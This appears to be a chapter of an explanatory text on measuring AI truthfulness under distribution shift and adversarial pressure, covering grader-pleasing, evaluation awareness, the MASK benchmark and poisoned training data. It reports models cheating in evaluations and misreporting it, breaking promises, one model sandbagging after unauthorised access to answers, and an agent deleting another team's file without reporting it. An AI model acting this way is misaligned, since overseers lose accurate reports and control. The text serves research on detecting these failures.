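R(D), the failure rate measured on ordinary inputs, applies only to inputs like those. Over time, users raise new subjects, developers give the model new tools, and the model changes with each update. The failure rate under shift, R(D′), can then be far higher than R(D), even when no one is trying to make the model fail.

### Kinds of shift

For the medical assistant, the changes might be:

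- a new subject: parents ask about children's doses, when earlier questions were about adults
- a new style or language: patients write in slang or in Tagalog instead of in full English sentences
- longer conversations: a patient asks forty questions in a row instead of two
- a move from chat to work with tools: the assistant starts updating patient records and reporting what it did
- further fine-tuning: the hospital trains the assistant on its own documents after the tests are over
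- a move from tests to real use: patients' questions differ from the testers' questions, perhaps in ways that the model can recognise

Fine-tuning means extra training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples. Unlike the other cases, it changes p(x) rather than D, so the model's answers can change even when the questions stay the same.

Some shifts bring nothing new and only make familiar inputs more or less common. Suppose that no input is more than r times as common under D′ as under D. Then

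R(D′) ≤ r × R(D)

because no input's contribution to the average grows by more than a factor of r. In the earlier example, the assistant failed in 5 of 10,000 ordinary conversations, and then in 4% of conversations on the children's ward. Suppose that 100 of the ordinary conversations were about children, and that 4 of the 5 failures were among them. The move to the ward makes such conversations 100 times as common, so the failure rate there cannot exceed 100 × 0.05% = 5%. Anyone who had sorted the old failures by the patient's age could even have predicted the 4%, though only roughly, since the sample is small.

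The bound doesn't help if the new inputs never occurred before, because r is then infinite. The model's behaviour on them depends on which rule it learned in training, and the training data may not determine that rule.

### Two rules that fit the same training data

Suppose that developers reward the assistant each time a grader marks its answer as true. The assistant could earn high scores by following either of these rules:

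- truth-telling: say what is true
- grader-pleasing: say what the grader approves

Telling the truth and pleasing the grader produce the same answer whenever the grader is right, so no amount of such data can distinguish between the two rules. They produce different answers when the grader would get a question wrong or when nobody will grade it. For example, if asked about a rare drug interaction, an assistant that follows the first rule gives its best answer, while one that follows the second gives the answer most likely to satisfy a busy reviewer.

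If the grader makes mistakes during training, a model can score higher by predicting the grader's judgements than by telling the truth. With a grader that is wrong on 2% of questions, a model that always told the truth would score 98%, and a model that predicted the grader perfectly would score 100%.

Similar problems occur in other kinds of machine learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a game-playing program that learned to run to the right instead of collecting the coin that earned it rewards, and a pneumonia-diagnosis program that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. The paper calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

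Developers usually deal with a wrong rule by adding examples where it fails. This should work for the coin, which they can move, but it may not work for grader-pleasing, because a model that predicts the grader's verdicts will score well on the new examples too.

Models trained only to predict text may follow yet another rule and say what people usually write. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) gave an early demonstration in *TruthfulQA*. They wrote 817 questions, in 38 categories, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. (GPT-3's answer about the broken mirror comes from this test.) The best model, a version of GPT-3, was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a human participant who had internet access.

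The largest models were generally the least truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Larger models seem to have learned misconceptions better. The phrasing of the questions was probably not the cause, because larger models did better on control questions that had the same form but did not involve misconceptions.

TruthfulQA combines distribution shift with adversarial design. Lin and colleagues tested draft questions on GPT-3 and discarded the ones it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote another 380 using what they had learned about its weaknesses. The finding that larger models were less truthful no longer holds as a general rule, since models trained with more computing power tended to have more accurate beliefs in Ren and colleagues' tests. Developers have since trained models much more heavily to score well with graders,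 so the bigger worry now is probably that models say what graders like.

### Training honesty in one place and testing it in another

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed training a model to answer honestly in some categories of question, then testing whether it is honest in others. For example, developers could train it on geography and chemistry and test it on medicine.

A wrong answer about medicine might come from ignorance, so testers would have to compare it with the model's elicited belief, or with the answers of a second copy whose training also included medicine. A right answer is ambiguous too, because a model that aims to please its grader would also give it if it expected the grader to know medicine. The most informative categories are therefore those where the model knows the truth but has reason to think the grader does not.

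A model's own secrets are one such category. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to admit factual mistakes and tested whether it would also admit to a hidden goal:

1. They generated 385 school-level questions in 12 subjects, each with a right and a wrong answer, and made two short dialogues from each question.
2. In one dialogue the model answers correctly and in the other it answers wrongly. The user then asks whether the answer was true, and the model tells the truth about it.
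3. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on both of the model's turns, so it learned to make some mistakes as well as to admit them.
4. They gave it four tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns. Each prompt contained a hidden goal alongside the user's goal, such as booking only American Airlines flights even though they cost far more, and told the model to keep it secret.
5. After each task, they asked the model whether it had a hidden objective.

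The original GPT-4.1 always denied having a hidden goal. The fine-tuned model nearly always confessed when it had one, and it falsely confessed at most 1% of the time when it did not. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98, compared with 0 for the original. A score of 1 would mean that the model confessed every time it had a hidden goal and never when it had none. Under further questioning, the fine-tuned model revealed between 28% and 100% of the hidden goal's details, depending on the task, while the original revealed none.

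The model remained honest despite this large shift, at least in this experiment. The subject changed from school facts to the model's own instructions, the conversations became at least ten times longer, and some tasks involved tools.

Li and colleagues then varied the training data to find out why. In one version, the dialogues supplied the wrong answers and the model learned only to say they were wrong. This model revealed no details on any task, and it confessed much less on two of the four. Honesty generalized mainly when the model admitted its own mistakes. This may be because learning to make mistakes also makes a model worse at admitting them. A copy that learned only the wrong answers judged its own answers correctly 72% of the time, down from 99%, which left more for the training in admitting mistakes to correct.

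In another version of the experiment, Li and colleagues compared training a model to say what is true with training it to say what it believes. They collected hard exam questions that GPT-4.1 got wrong on all ten attempts, usually in the same way, which suggests that it believed its wrong answers. They trained one copy to say that the wrong answer was false, and another to affirm it. The copy trained to say what it believed kept much of its tendency to confess hidden goals, while the copy trained to say what was true mostly lost it.

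That result raises a problem for correcting a model's false beliefs, which is an obvious way to make it more truthful. If the training changes only what the model says, the model may learn to repeat whatever the trainer wants to hear. Li and colleagues tested only one model with one kind of question, so the result may not hold generally.

The main experiment has a serious confound. The prompts told the model to keep its goal secret, so confessing meant disobeying an instruction, and fine-tuning had made GPT-4.1 less obedient. When a user's request conflicted with the developer's instructions, it followed the developer 61% of the time, down from 72%. Li and colleagues think this contributed to the confessions but was probably not the main cause. They also caution that a model may not be able to put a goal it acquired in training into words, so such goals may work differently from those written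 in its prompt. The fine-tuned model was more honest about its hidden goals afterwards, but it still pursued them as successfully as before.

### Making the grader and the developer disagree

Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research tested for grader-pleasing more directly. They changed what a model believed about its grader and measured whether the model's honesty changed.

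The researchers fine-tuned models on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, that described the grader's preference as an established fact. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model may disbelieve it or realise that it is being tested. The documents covered what people and graders wanted but never showed an AI acting on it, so the model could not copy the behaviour.

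They made two copies of each model. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task at all costs and an OpenAI leadership that demands honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Including the leadership matters because a model that learned only about the grader might assume that its developers wanted the same thing. A model that follows its developers should be more honest in the first case, and one that tries to please the grader should be more honest in the second.

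The models then had to complete a coding task. A supervisor asked them to promise not to use a file-editing tool, which they needed in order to finish. The table gives the share of runs in which a model made the promise and broke it, for two checkpoints (versions saved during training) of OpenAI's o3:

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
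| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader's scores strengthen whatever earned reward, seems to have made honesty depend much more on the grader. The change of belief changed the odds of breaking the promise (the chance of breaking it divided by the chance of keeping it) by a factor of 2 for the early checkpoint and 68 for the late one. The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents as it did after seeing documents that described a grader that rewards finishing.

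A second test, in which the model faced penalties unless it falsified regulatory reports, showed a similar pattern. An evaluator who saw only the 9% would think the late checkpoint fairly trustworthy and would not expect the 87%.

These checkpoints had no safety training, so the figures do not apply to the publicly released o3. The figures also come from a single training run and from short tasks that resembled the situations in the documents. Fine-tuning might also have changed the models in unintended ways.

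However, two further results make the interpretation more convincing. In tests of harmless choices, such as whether to write single or double quotation marks in code, the grader's influence grew during training. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set users against leadership, or either against a fictional European law. The method also gave roughly the right answer on models with a known history. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that cheated on coding tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted one of that version's coding habits by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model.

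The method clearly failed in one case. A model that the researchers had trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to weak training, which is plausible since the model was also the least consistent in other checks. They also had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably, so finding no grader-pleasing in a new model would be weak evidence of honesty.

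### When the model itself changes

Developers often update a model after testing it, and the test results may not hold for the updated model. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that two models can give identical answers to every possible question and still respond very differently to the same update, so no test based only on questions and answers can tell them apart before the update.

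A model with just two parameters is enough to see why. Let its output be w₂ × w₁ × x, and consider two versions:

- version A has w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1
- version B has w₁ = 100 and w₂ = 0.01

Both versions return x for every input. Training adjusts each parameter in proportion to its effect on the output, and that effect depends on the size of the other parameter. Suppose an update subtracts 0.0001 × w₂ from w₁ and 0.0001 × w₁ from w₂. In version A, both parameters fall from 1 to 0.9999, and the output is still 0.9998x. In version B, w₁ hardly changes from 100, but w₂ falls from 0.01 to zero, so the output is zero for every input.

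A large network has billions of parameters and far more room for such differences. Bakman and colleagues built fragile language models on purpose, by training them towards two aims at once. The model as it stood had to answer correctly, and the model as it would be after one update on 32 harmless examples had to answer falsely. They measured honesty as accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. For Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, the share of correct answers was:

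| Data used for one update | Original model | Fragile model |
|---|---|---|
| No update | 58.8% | 54.9% |
| The 32 general instructions from its training | 58.2% | 6.2% |
| Other instructions from the same collection | 57.8% | 8.1% |
| Instructions from a different collection | 57.5% | 52.6% |
| Maths problems | 57.8% | 54.9% |

Before the update, the fragile model looked only slightly worse than the original. After one harmless update, it got almost everything wrong, provided the update data resembled what its makers had planned for. A fragile version of Mistral-7B, another open model, depended less on that resemblance. Updating it on instructions from a different collection cut its accuracy from 61.4% to 18.5%, though updating it on maths problems cut it only to 52.8%.

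Bakman and colleagues do not claim that such fragility is common in ordinary training, and their original models hardly changed. The experiment is better evidence about what a malicious supplier could hide than about what usually happens. But they think milder versions, in which honesty fades after many harmless updates, might arise naturally. The hospital that fine-tunes its assistant should therefore repeat the tests on the new version, because the old results came from a different model.

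### From answering questions to doing work

A model that works with tools makes claims about its own actions as well as about the world. When it reviews medical records, the claim "I checked every record" can be false even if the model's medical knowledge is complete, and the user may have asked for help to avoid checking the records themselves. Honest reporting is also harder to ensure for these claims, because if the model has cut corners, a truthful report will make its work look worse.

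The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this in tests of hacking ability. In each test, a model must find a "flag", a string of characters hidden in a simulated computer system, using only permitted methods. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as pursuing the goal through an action outside the task's scope or against its rules. Models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target, and probed the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer.

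All five models cheated in some of their runs. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, gives the rates over 475 runs each:

- GPT-5.4: 14.1%
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6%
- GPT-5.5: 11.4%
- Claude Opus 4.7: 9.1%
- Claude Mythos Preview: 7.8%

If the runs were independent, each rate would have a margin of error of two or three percentage points, so the order of the three GPT models may be due to chance. The rates are also lower bounds, because AISI used a language model to find the cheating, and the model may have missed some.

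AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged an action but described it as allowed, and AISI accepts that some may have misunderstood the rules. Constantin makes the stronger claim that most would not admit to having done anything wrong.

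The distinction between a lie and a sincere error matters a great deal for measuring honesty, but less for measuring truthfulness. If a model says "this was allowed" and believes it, the model is being honest, but the statement is still false. If the model had the rules in front of it, the falsehood is also negligent. These tests do not establish how many of the false accounts were lies.

Reading the models' reasoning did not resolve this. The models often cheated without writing anything about it first. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

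By contrast, Li and colleagues' models confessed almost perfectly, but their task was easier because the prompt stated the hidden goal explicitly and the model only had to repeat it. A model that cheats on its own initiative has to recognise that it broke a rule before it can say so. Neither study tried self-report fine-tuning on this kind of cheating, which would be a good test of how well the method generalises.

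Cheating rates also depend heavily on the test. METR, an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. But AISI caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating slightly less often than the older GPT-5.4.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, December 2026) describes a more recent comparison by the AI security company Gray Swan, which used 25 scenarios in 11 environments. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash 62.8%. OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest rates.

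The 0.8% and AISI's 12.6% come from different tasks, and a comparison between companies doesn't show how newer models differ from older ones. The two figures therefore don't establish that OpenAI nearly eliminated cheating in five months. Some of the improvement may well be real, since 0.8% is very low, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

A low cheating rate also doesn't show whether a model is honest about the cheating that remains. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. The agent said nothing false, so a grader who counted false claims would have found nothing wrong.

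### When a model can recognise a test

Every test involves a shift, because testers' inputs never quite match users' inputs. The shift is especially troublesome if the model detects it. This evaluation awareness, or recognition that it is being tested, lets a grader-pleasing model be honest when it expects someone to check and careless or dishonest otherwise.

Models can certainly tell many tests from real use, as GPT-5.2 did when Williams and colleagues asked it to sort conversations. Imagine a model that sorts equally well, so that it misses at most 1.1% of test conversations and mistakes 5.4% of real ones for tests. It never states a negligent falsehood when it thinks it is being tested, but it states one in 10% of all other conversations. Its failure rates would be:

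- on a traditional test, at most 1.1% × 10% ≈ 0.1%
- in real use, 94.6% × 10% ≈ 9.5%

The test would understate the real rate by a factor of at least 86, and a larger sample would not correct this. Replaying real conversations would give a much better estimate of the failure rate, also about 9.5%, because GPT-5.2 rarely took those simulations for tests.

There is no evidence that GPT-5.2 behaves like this imaginary model. GPT-5.2 sorted the conversations because someone asked it to. A model that can spot a test may not consider whether it is being tested unless prompted, and may not act differently even if it does.

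Some models think about graders unprompted. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out such reasoning, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts. Models may also think about graders without writing it down. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

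Awareness of being evaluated can also change what models do. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Fable 5's internal representation of the grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training. GPT-5.5 noticed that the grader's preferences in a coding task conflicted with the users', treated this as a test, and wrote the code the way the users would prefer. This apparently good behaviour is weak evidence of what the model would do if it did not suspect a test.

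Being watched does not always make a model more honest. Claude Mythos Preview once gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

To correct a test score for evaluation awareness, testers therefore need to know how much the model's failure rate on the same tasks changes when it suspects a test, not just how often it suspects one. If a model suspects a test in 30% of conversations but is equally truthful in all of them, the score needs no correction. The score could be badly wrong on any test the model recognises if it suspects a test in only 5% of conversations but often lies in the rest.

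To test how a model's belief that it is being evaluated affects its behaviour, it is better to change that belief and keep the task fixed than to compare conversations in which the model mentions a test with those in which it does not, because those conversations will usually involve different tasks. Højmark and colleagues suggest that their invented documents could be used to change the belief when studying other traits that evaluation awareness makes hard to measure. They are unsure whether this will keep working, since a more capable model might notice that someone had planted the belief and hide its usual behaviour.

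## Truthfulness when someone is trying to break it

Failure rates on ordinary and shifted inputs are averages, but an attacker looks for inputs that make the model fail, so the adversarial failure rate, W(A), is a worst case. It depends on who is attacking, so a claim of robustness means little without a threat model. For example, a model could withstand anything a patient types and still have no defence against the company that writes its instructions.

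### Who attacks, and with how many tries

The likeliest attackers of a deployed assistant are:

- a user, who controls only their own messages, like the fake doctor
- an operator (a business that builds a product on the model), which also writes the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users don't normally see
- the author of a document that the model retrieves, who controls that text and nothing else

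A user who extracts a falsehood usually knows what they did, though they may show the answer to someone who doesn't. The other two attackers are more worrying here because their victim is an ordinary user who asked an ordinary question. A further kind of attacker can alter the training data, which changes the model itself.

The number of attempts an attacker gets matters as much as their access. If attempts are independent, an attack that works 10% of the time has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. A user can keep trying for hours, but someone who plants a fake leaflet on the web may never find out whether it worked, unless they can test it on the same assistant first.

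A threat model also has to define success for the attacker. Hilton's attacker succeeds if the model produces any negligent falsehood. An attacker who needs the assistant to say "8 grams" about one painkiller has a harder task, so a model could do well against this attacker and badly against Hilton's.

### Three failures that look alike

Suppose that the assistant tells three people that the adult limit is 8 grams, when it is 4:

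- The operator's system prompt tells it to reassure customers about high doses. Asked neutrally, it says 4 grams.
- A user argues over several messages that the regulator has raised the limit, and the assistant comes to accept this.
- The assistant retrieves a fake leaflet and repeats the figure in it.

Testers often count all of these as successful attacks, but they are different failures:

| What the model does | Failure of honesty? | Failure of truthfulness? |
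|---|---|---|
| Asserts what it believes is false | Yes | Yes, if its belief is right |
| Accepts a false belief and states it | No | Yes |
| Repeats false material | Only if it disbelieves the material | Yes, unless it merely reports what the material says |

The second and third are not always negligent. A perfect forgery of a leaflet for a new drug might fool any system, but a system should at least double-check a leaflet that gives twice a well-known limit.

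The two failures need different remedies. Training a model to say what it believes should help if it lies under pressure, but not if it believes the fake doctor. Testers can tell these cases apart by asking the neutral question in a fresh conversation and again at the end of the attacked one, once the pressure has stopped. If the model answers 4 grams in the fresh conversation and still answers 8 in the attacked one, the attack probably changed its belief. If it goes back to 4, it was probably lying.

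### How MASK detects a lie

The MASK benchmark targets the first failure. It contains 1,500 examples, of which 1,000 are public. Ren and colleagues built each one around a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.) The test then runs as follows:

1. Ask the model the question neutrally three times. For yes-or-no propositions, also ask two related questions. If the answers conflict, the model has no belief for the purposes of the test.
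2. Send a pressure prompt, written by a person, that gives the model a reason to state a falsehood.
3. Have a second language model read each response and record which version of the proposition it asserts, if any.
4. Compare the statement made under pressure with the belief. If they differ, the model lied.

Suppose that the pressure prompt asks for a press statement on behalf of a politician who boasts of having almost ended poverty. The possible results include:

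| Neutral answers | Press statement | MASK's verdict | Truthful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5% | Above 5% | Honest | Yes |
| Above 5% | Not above 5% | Lie | No |
| Above 5% | Avoids the figure | Evasive | Yes |
| Not above 5% | Not above 5% | Honest but inaccurate | No |
| Inconsistent | Not above 5% | No belief | No |

The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie, so every row except the second counts towards it. The last two rows contain falsehoods, but MASK is designed not to penalise them because it measures honesty rather than truthfulness. As a result, the least knowledgeable models can score well. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, lied in 13.1% of examples, the lowest rate in the study, but its beliefs were accurate in only 23.0%.

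The pressure comes in six forms. Some prompts invite the model to misreport well-known facts or to make up statistics. Others ask it to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, to stand by an earlier falsehood, or to write disinformation. In the sixth form, the system prompt privately gives the model some facts and encourages it to tell the user something else. Ren and colleagues skip the belief questions for this form because the prompt already supplies the truth.

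MASK also excludes prompts that claim new evidence, because such a prompt might change what the model believes. The model would still state its old belief when asked a neutral question in a separate conversation, so the comparison would count a persuaded model as lying. MASK would therefore exclude the fake doctor's story about the regulator.

In MASK's threat model, the attacker controls the system prompt and the user's messages but cannot adapt. The prompt writers worked against seven models from 2024, including versions of Claude 3.5, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.1. Any later model is tested on a fixed list of prompts shaped by those models' weaknesses. The score is an average over that list, so it may be far below W(A).

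### The original results

Ren and colleagues tested each prompt once on every model and ten times on most of them. For five well-known models, the results were:

| Model | Explicitly honest | Lied | Lied at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 44.9% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 63.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.8% | 53.5% | 67.4% |
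| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 71.2% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B lied at about the same rate, but Claude was explicitly honest more than twice as often as Llama. Llama evaded the question or had no consistent belief on half of the examples.

The last column shows how much an attacker gains by repeating a prompt. Over ten runs, 42.1% of prompts made Claude lie at least once. If every prompt had a 26.6% chance of doing so on each run, about 95% would have succeeded. Claude's lies must therefore have been concentrated on certain prompts, and an attacker whose prompt has failed several times would do better to write a new one.

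Two checks suggest that the test mostly detects real lies. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic verdicts 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, outside the role that the prompt had given it, whether its previous answer was true. Excluding evasive answers, its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time. The test is therefore accurate enough to distinguish a model that lies in a quarter of cases from one that lies in more than half, but too error-prone to establish a rate of 1%.

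A plain instruction in the system prompt to be honest helped a little, raising the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and by 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. Operators who want a more honest assistant can easily add one, but this won't help if the operator is the attacker and leaves it out.

### Later scores

Newer models' honesty scores vary widely. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 private examples, Claude Sonnet 4 with extended reasoning scored 95.3%, and the two best scores are about 96%. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, both released within months of Claude Sonnet 4, scored 55.9% and 49.7% respectively. Reasoning may help, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 82.1% with it and 72.3% without. The scores again count evasion and missing beliefs as honest, and these make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses across models. A model that scored 96%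 could therefore have explicitly told the truth in only about two thirds of cases.

The 2026 blog post *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* describes a similar split among seven newer models. Most still fitted the original pattern, in which models trained with more computing power were more accurate but less honest. Two were among the most accurate but were also much more honest than this pattern would suggest. More capable models therefore don't necessarily lie more, and the difference probably lies in how developers train them.

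xAI, the developer of Grok, has used MASK to decide whether its models are fit for release. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes its criterion as a dishonesty rate of less than one in two, and objects that xAI did not make clear how it derived the threshold from a model of the risks. The criterion did not hold for long. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, xAI announced Grok Code Fast 1 a week after publishing the framework, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued that people would use the model for coding rather than as a general assistant.

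xAI's recent figures are far lower. *Grok 4.5 Model Card* reports 0.67%, and *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports 1.90%. But xAI now uses a modified version, MASK-Rectified, which does not count a false statement as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. This is a defensible response to the dispute over requested essays and fiction, but it means the new figures can't be compared with Grok 2's 63.0%. The rise from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 is on the same test and may be real. If xAI used 1,000 questions, the number of lies rose from about 7 to 19.

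### An attack through the training data

Liu, Yu and colleagues (February 2026) reported in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* that about 83% yielded to pressure on MASK, though it is unclear from their summary whether this is a share of models or of answers. The figure comes from an experiment in the 2025 edition of their report, so it does not cover the models of 2026.

Their new experiment concerns an attacker, or a careless supplier, who can affect what a model learns. They fine-tuned four open models on ordinary instructions mixed with flawed medical answers, then used MASK to test honesty on facts supplied in the prompt. Even when only 1% of the examples were flawed, dishonesty rose by about 30 percentage points in Qwen3-235B and about 24 in Seed-OSS-36B, compared with the original models. Reducing the share of flawed examples from 50% to 1% lowered dishonesty only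 modestly. In a related test, training on subtle errors often did as much damage as training on severe ones, so poisoned data may be hard to catch by reading it.

The flawed answers may not be responsible for the whole rise. Liu and colleagues measured the change from the original model, not from a copy trained only on the clean instructions, and fine-tuning on anything can weaken earlier training. Removing most of the flawed answers helped only modestly, which also fits that explanation.

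They found a similar problem with feedback. Models trained on conversations rated highly by simulated users with biased preferences became more dishonest than models trained on conversations rated highly by normal users. If a developer trains on users' ratings, a group of users might therefore be able to make an assistant less honest without changing its prompts or code.

### When a user keeps pushing

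An attacker can also try to persuade the model to change its position. Liu and colleagues had eight language models try to persuade two others, and measured how far the targets' opinions shifted. They then trained the targets to resist, partly by rewarding them for sticking to positions they held strongly. This reduced the average shift by about 60% for the smaller target and 49% for the larger, without lowering their scores on general ability tests.

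This reward favours holding firm whether or not the persuader is right. An assistant that ignores both the fake doctor and a pharmacist with a genuine correction is more stubborn, but not necessarily more truthful. A better test would mix sound and unsound arguments and give credit for changing position only when the evidence supports it.

Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026), in *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds*, avoided part of this problem by using questions with known answers and giving the model no new evidence. A truthful model that started with the right answer therefore had no reason to change it. After its first answer, the model faced eight rounds of pushback in random order. The user expressed doubt, dismissed the answer, suggested a wrong one, or appealed to emotion, experts or popular opinion.

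The study recorded both the answer and the conclusion of the model's written reasoning. In one case, Qwen3-32B had correctly said where tonsillar tissue is found, and the user asked, "Are you sure?" The model worked through the question again, concluded in its reasoning that the answer was C, and then told the user it was D. This attack requires no skill, and many users would send the same message without meaning to cause an error.

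Qwen3-32B can run with or without separate reasoning, which allows a direct comparison. On 700 general-knowledge questions, its answer flipped from right to wrong on 12.0% with separate reasoning and 30.1% without it. When the answer first flipped, the reasoning still reached the right one in 50.7% of cases with separate reasoning and 12.8% without it. On a harder set of questions, the reasoning did so in 50.0% and 14.6% of cases.

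Li, Krishnan and Padman conclude that reasoning creates the gap between what the model works out and what it says, but the counts seem to support a more favourable view of reasoning. Switching it on cut first flips from 179 to 67, a clear improvement for a user who sees only the answer. Flips in which the model's working was also wrong fell by nearly four fifths, from about 156 to about 33, while flips after correct working rose from about 23 to about 34.

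The remaining flips are failures of truthfulness, since the right answer was available, but the experiment can't establish the intent needed to call them dishonest. If the written reasoning expresses the model's belief, the answer contradicts that belief, as in a MASK lie. Nothing in the example, however, suggests that the model meant to deceive anyone. Some of the reasoning was also ambiguous. When an independent grader, GPT-4o, read the reasoning in 100 such cases, it found the same conclusion as the first grader in 86, no clear conclusion in 13 and a different one in 1.

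Trying to repair the answers by rewriting them to match the reasoning made things worse. On the general-knowledge questions, this corrected 13% of the answers it was applied to and changed 56% from right to wrong. Li, Krishnan and Padman attribute this to the reasoning, which by then mentioned the user's wrong suggestion as well as the right answer.

The finding is strongest for Qwen3. GPT-OSS-20B, which also reasons separately, showed a similar pattern on the harder questions, but it flipped only 17 times. Gemma 4, run without its separate reasoning mode, behaved more like Qwen3 with reasoning off. The newest commercial models may hold up much better. xAI reports that Grok 4.6 gives up correct answers only 0.04% of the time when the user includes misleading context with the question. But that is an internal test with prepared material, and a model could pass it and still give way to a user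 who adapts.

### One wording is not enough

*Refusal Is Not Robustness* (De and Pavuluri, August 2026) tested how models respond to pressure when abstaining is plainly the right response. The study used recordings of 51 people reading neutral sentences aloud, such as "The birch canoe slid on the smooth planks", with one hand in cold or warm water. The models saw only a transcript and had to rate the speaker's pain from 1 to 10.

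De and Pavuluri first checked that the transcripts contained no clues about pain. They trained a simple classifier to detect pain and measured how often it ranked a recording with pain above one without, where guessing would score 0.5. The classifier scored 0.622 from the sound of the voice and 0.489 from the words alone, so any confident rating based on the transcript is a fabrication.

They then applied pressure in three ways, each with three wordings. An authority prompt said that a doctor needed a number at once and that abstaining was not allowed. Another claimed that the patient's notes already recorded significant pain. In the third, the user suggested a rating of 8. The table counts a fabrication as confident if the model gave a rating and put its own confidence at 70% or more:

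| Model | Abstained, no pressure | Abstained under authority, average (range over wordings) | Confident fabrication, authority | Confident fabrication, suggested rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97% (92–100%) | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 96% (90–100%) | 0% | 3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 72% (29–100%) | 0% | 2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 59% (14–92%) | 15% | 42% |
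| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 57% (18–100%) | 1% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 37% (29–45%) | 53% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91% | 15% (0–45%) | 76% | 99% |

Six of the seven models looked equally trustworthy without pressure, but under pressure they ranged from almost immovable to almost useless. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash often made up a rating and reported high confidence in it. Some of these ratings were absurd, such as a pain score of 10, given with complete confidence, for a transcript that read "10 inches".

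The ranges matter as much as the averages because the results depend on wording. Under authority pressure, GPT-5.2 abstains 18% of the time with one wording and 100% with another. De and Pavuluri conclude that a test built on a single pressure prompt can show an effect that other wordings do not reproduce. They are right, although more than one wording affected GPT-5.2. Its average implies that it abstained about 53% of the time with the third wording, compared with its usual 100%.

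The average over many wordings is the better estimate of how the model responds to hurried doctors in general. The worst wording matters more when the concern is an attacker, who can try all three and keep the one that works. By that measure, GPT-5.2 stopped abstaining in 82% of cases. Three wordings are very few, so a determined attacker might find a more effective one.

Abstention alone is a crude measure, however. When GPT-5.2 gave a number, its average stated confidence was only 27%. The prompt had forbidden it to abstain, so a low rating marked as very uncertain was close to the best answer it could give. That rating could still mislead a doctor if the software displayed it without the confidence level. The study is also limited by its single set of recordings, its use of 51 transcripts in the pressure tests and its reliance on confidence levels that the models reported themselves.

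### Are lies more fragile than honest answers?

If a change of wording can remove a failure, defenders may be able to use rewording as a defence. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) gave models everyday dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises the user for a teammate's analysis, and correcting the mistake would cost the user a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model recommends either correcting the mistake or staying silent.

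Yuan and colleagues then reworded the dilemma, sampled the answer again, or added random noise to the model's internal activity. All three changed deceptive recommendations into honest ones more often than the reverse. Reasoning before answering also made the models more honest. They suggest that deceptive answers occupy smaller regions of a model's internal space, so almost any disturbance tends to push the model out of them.

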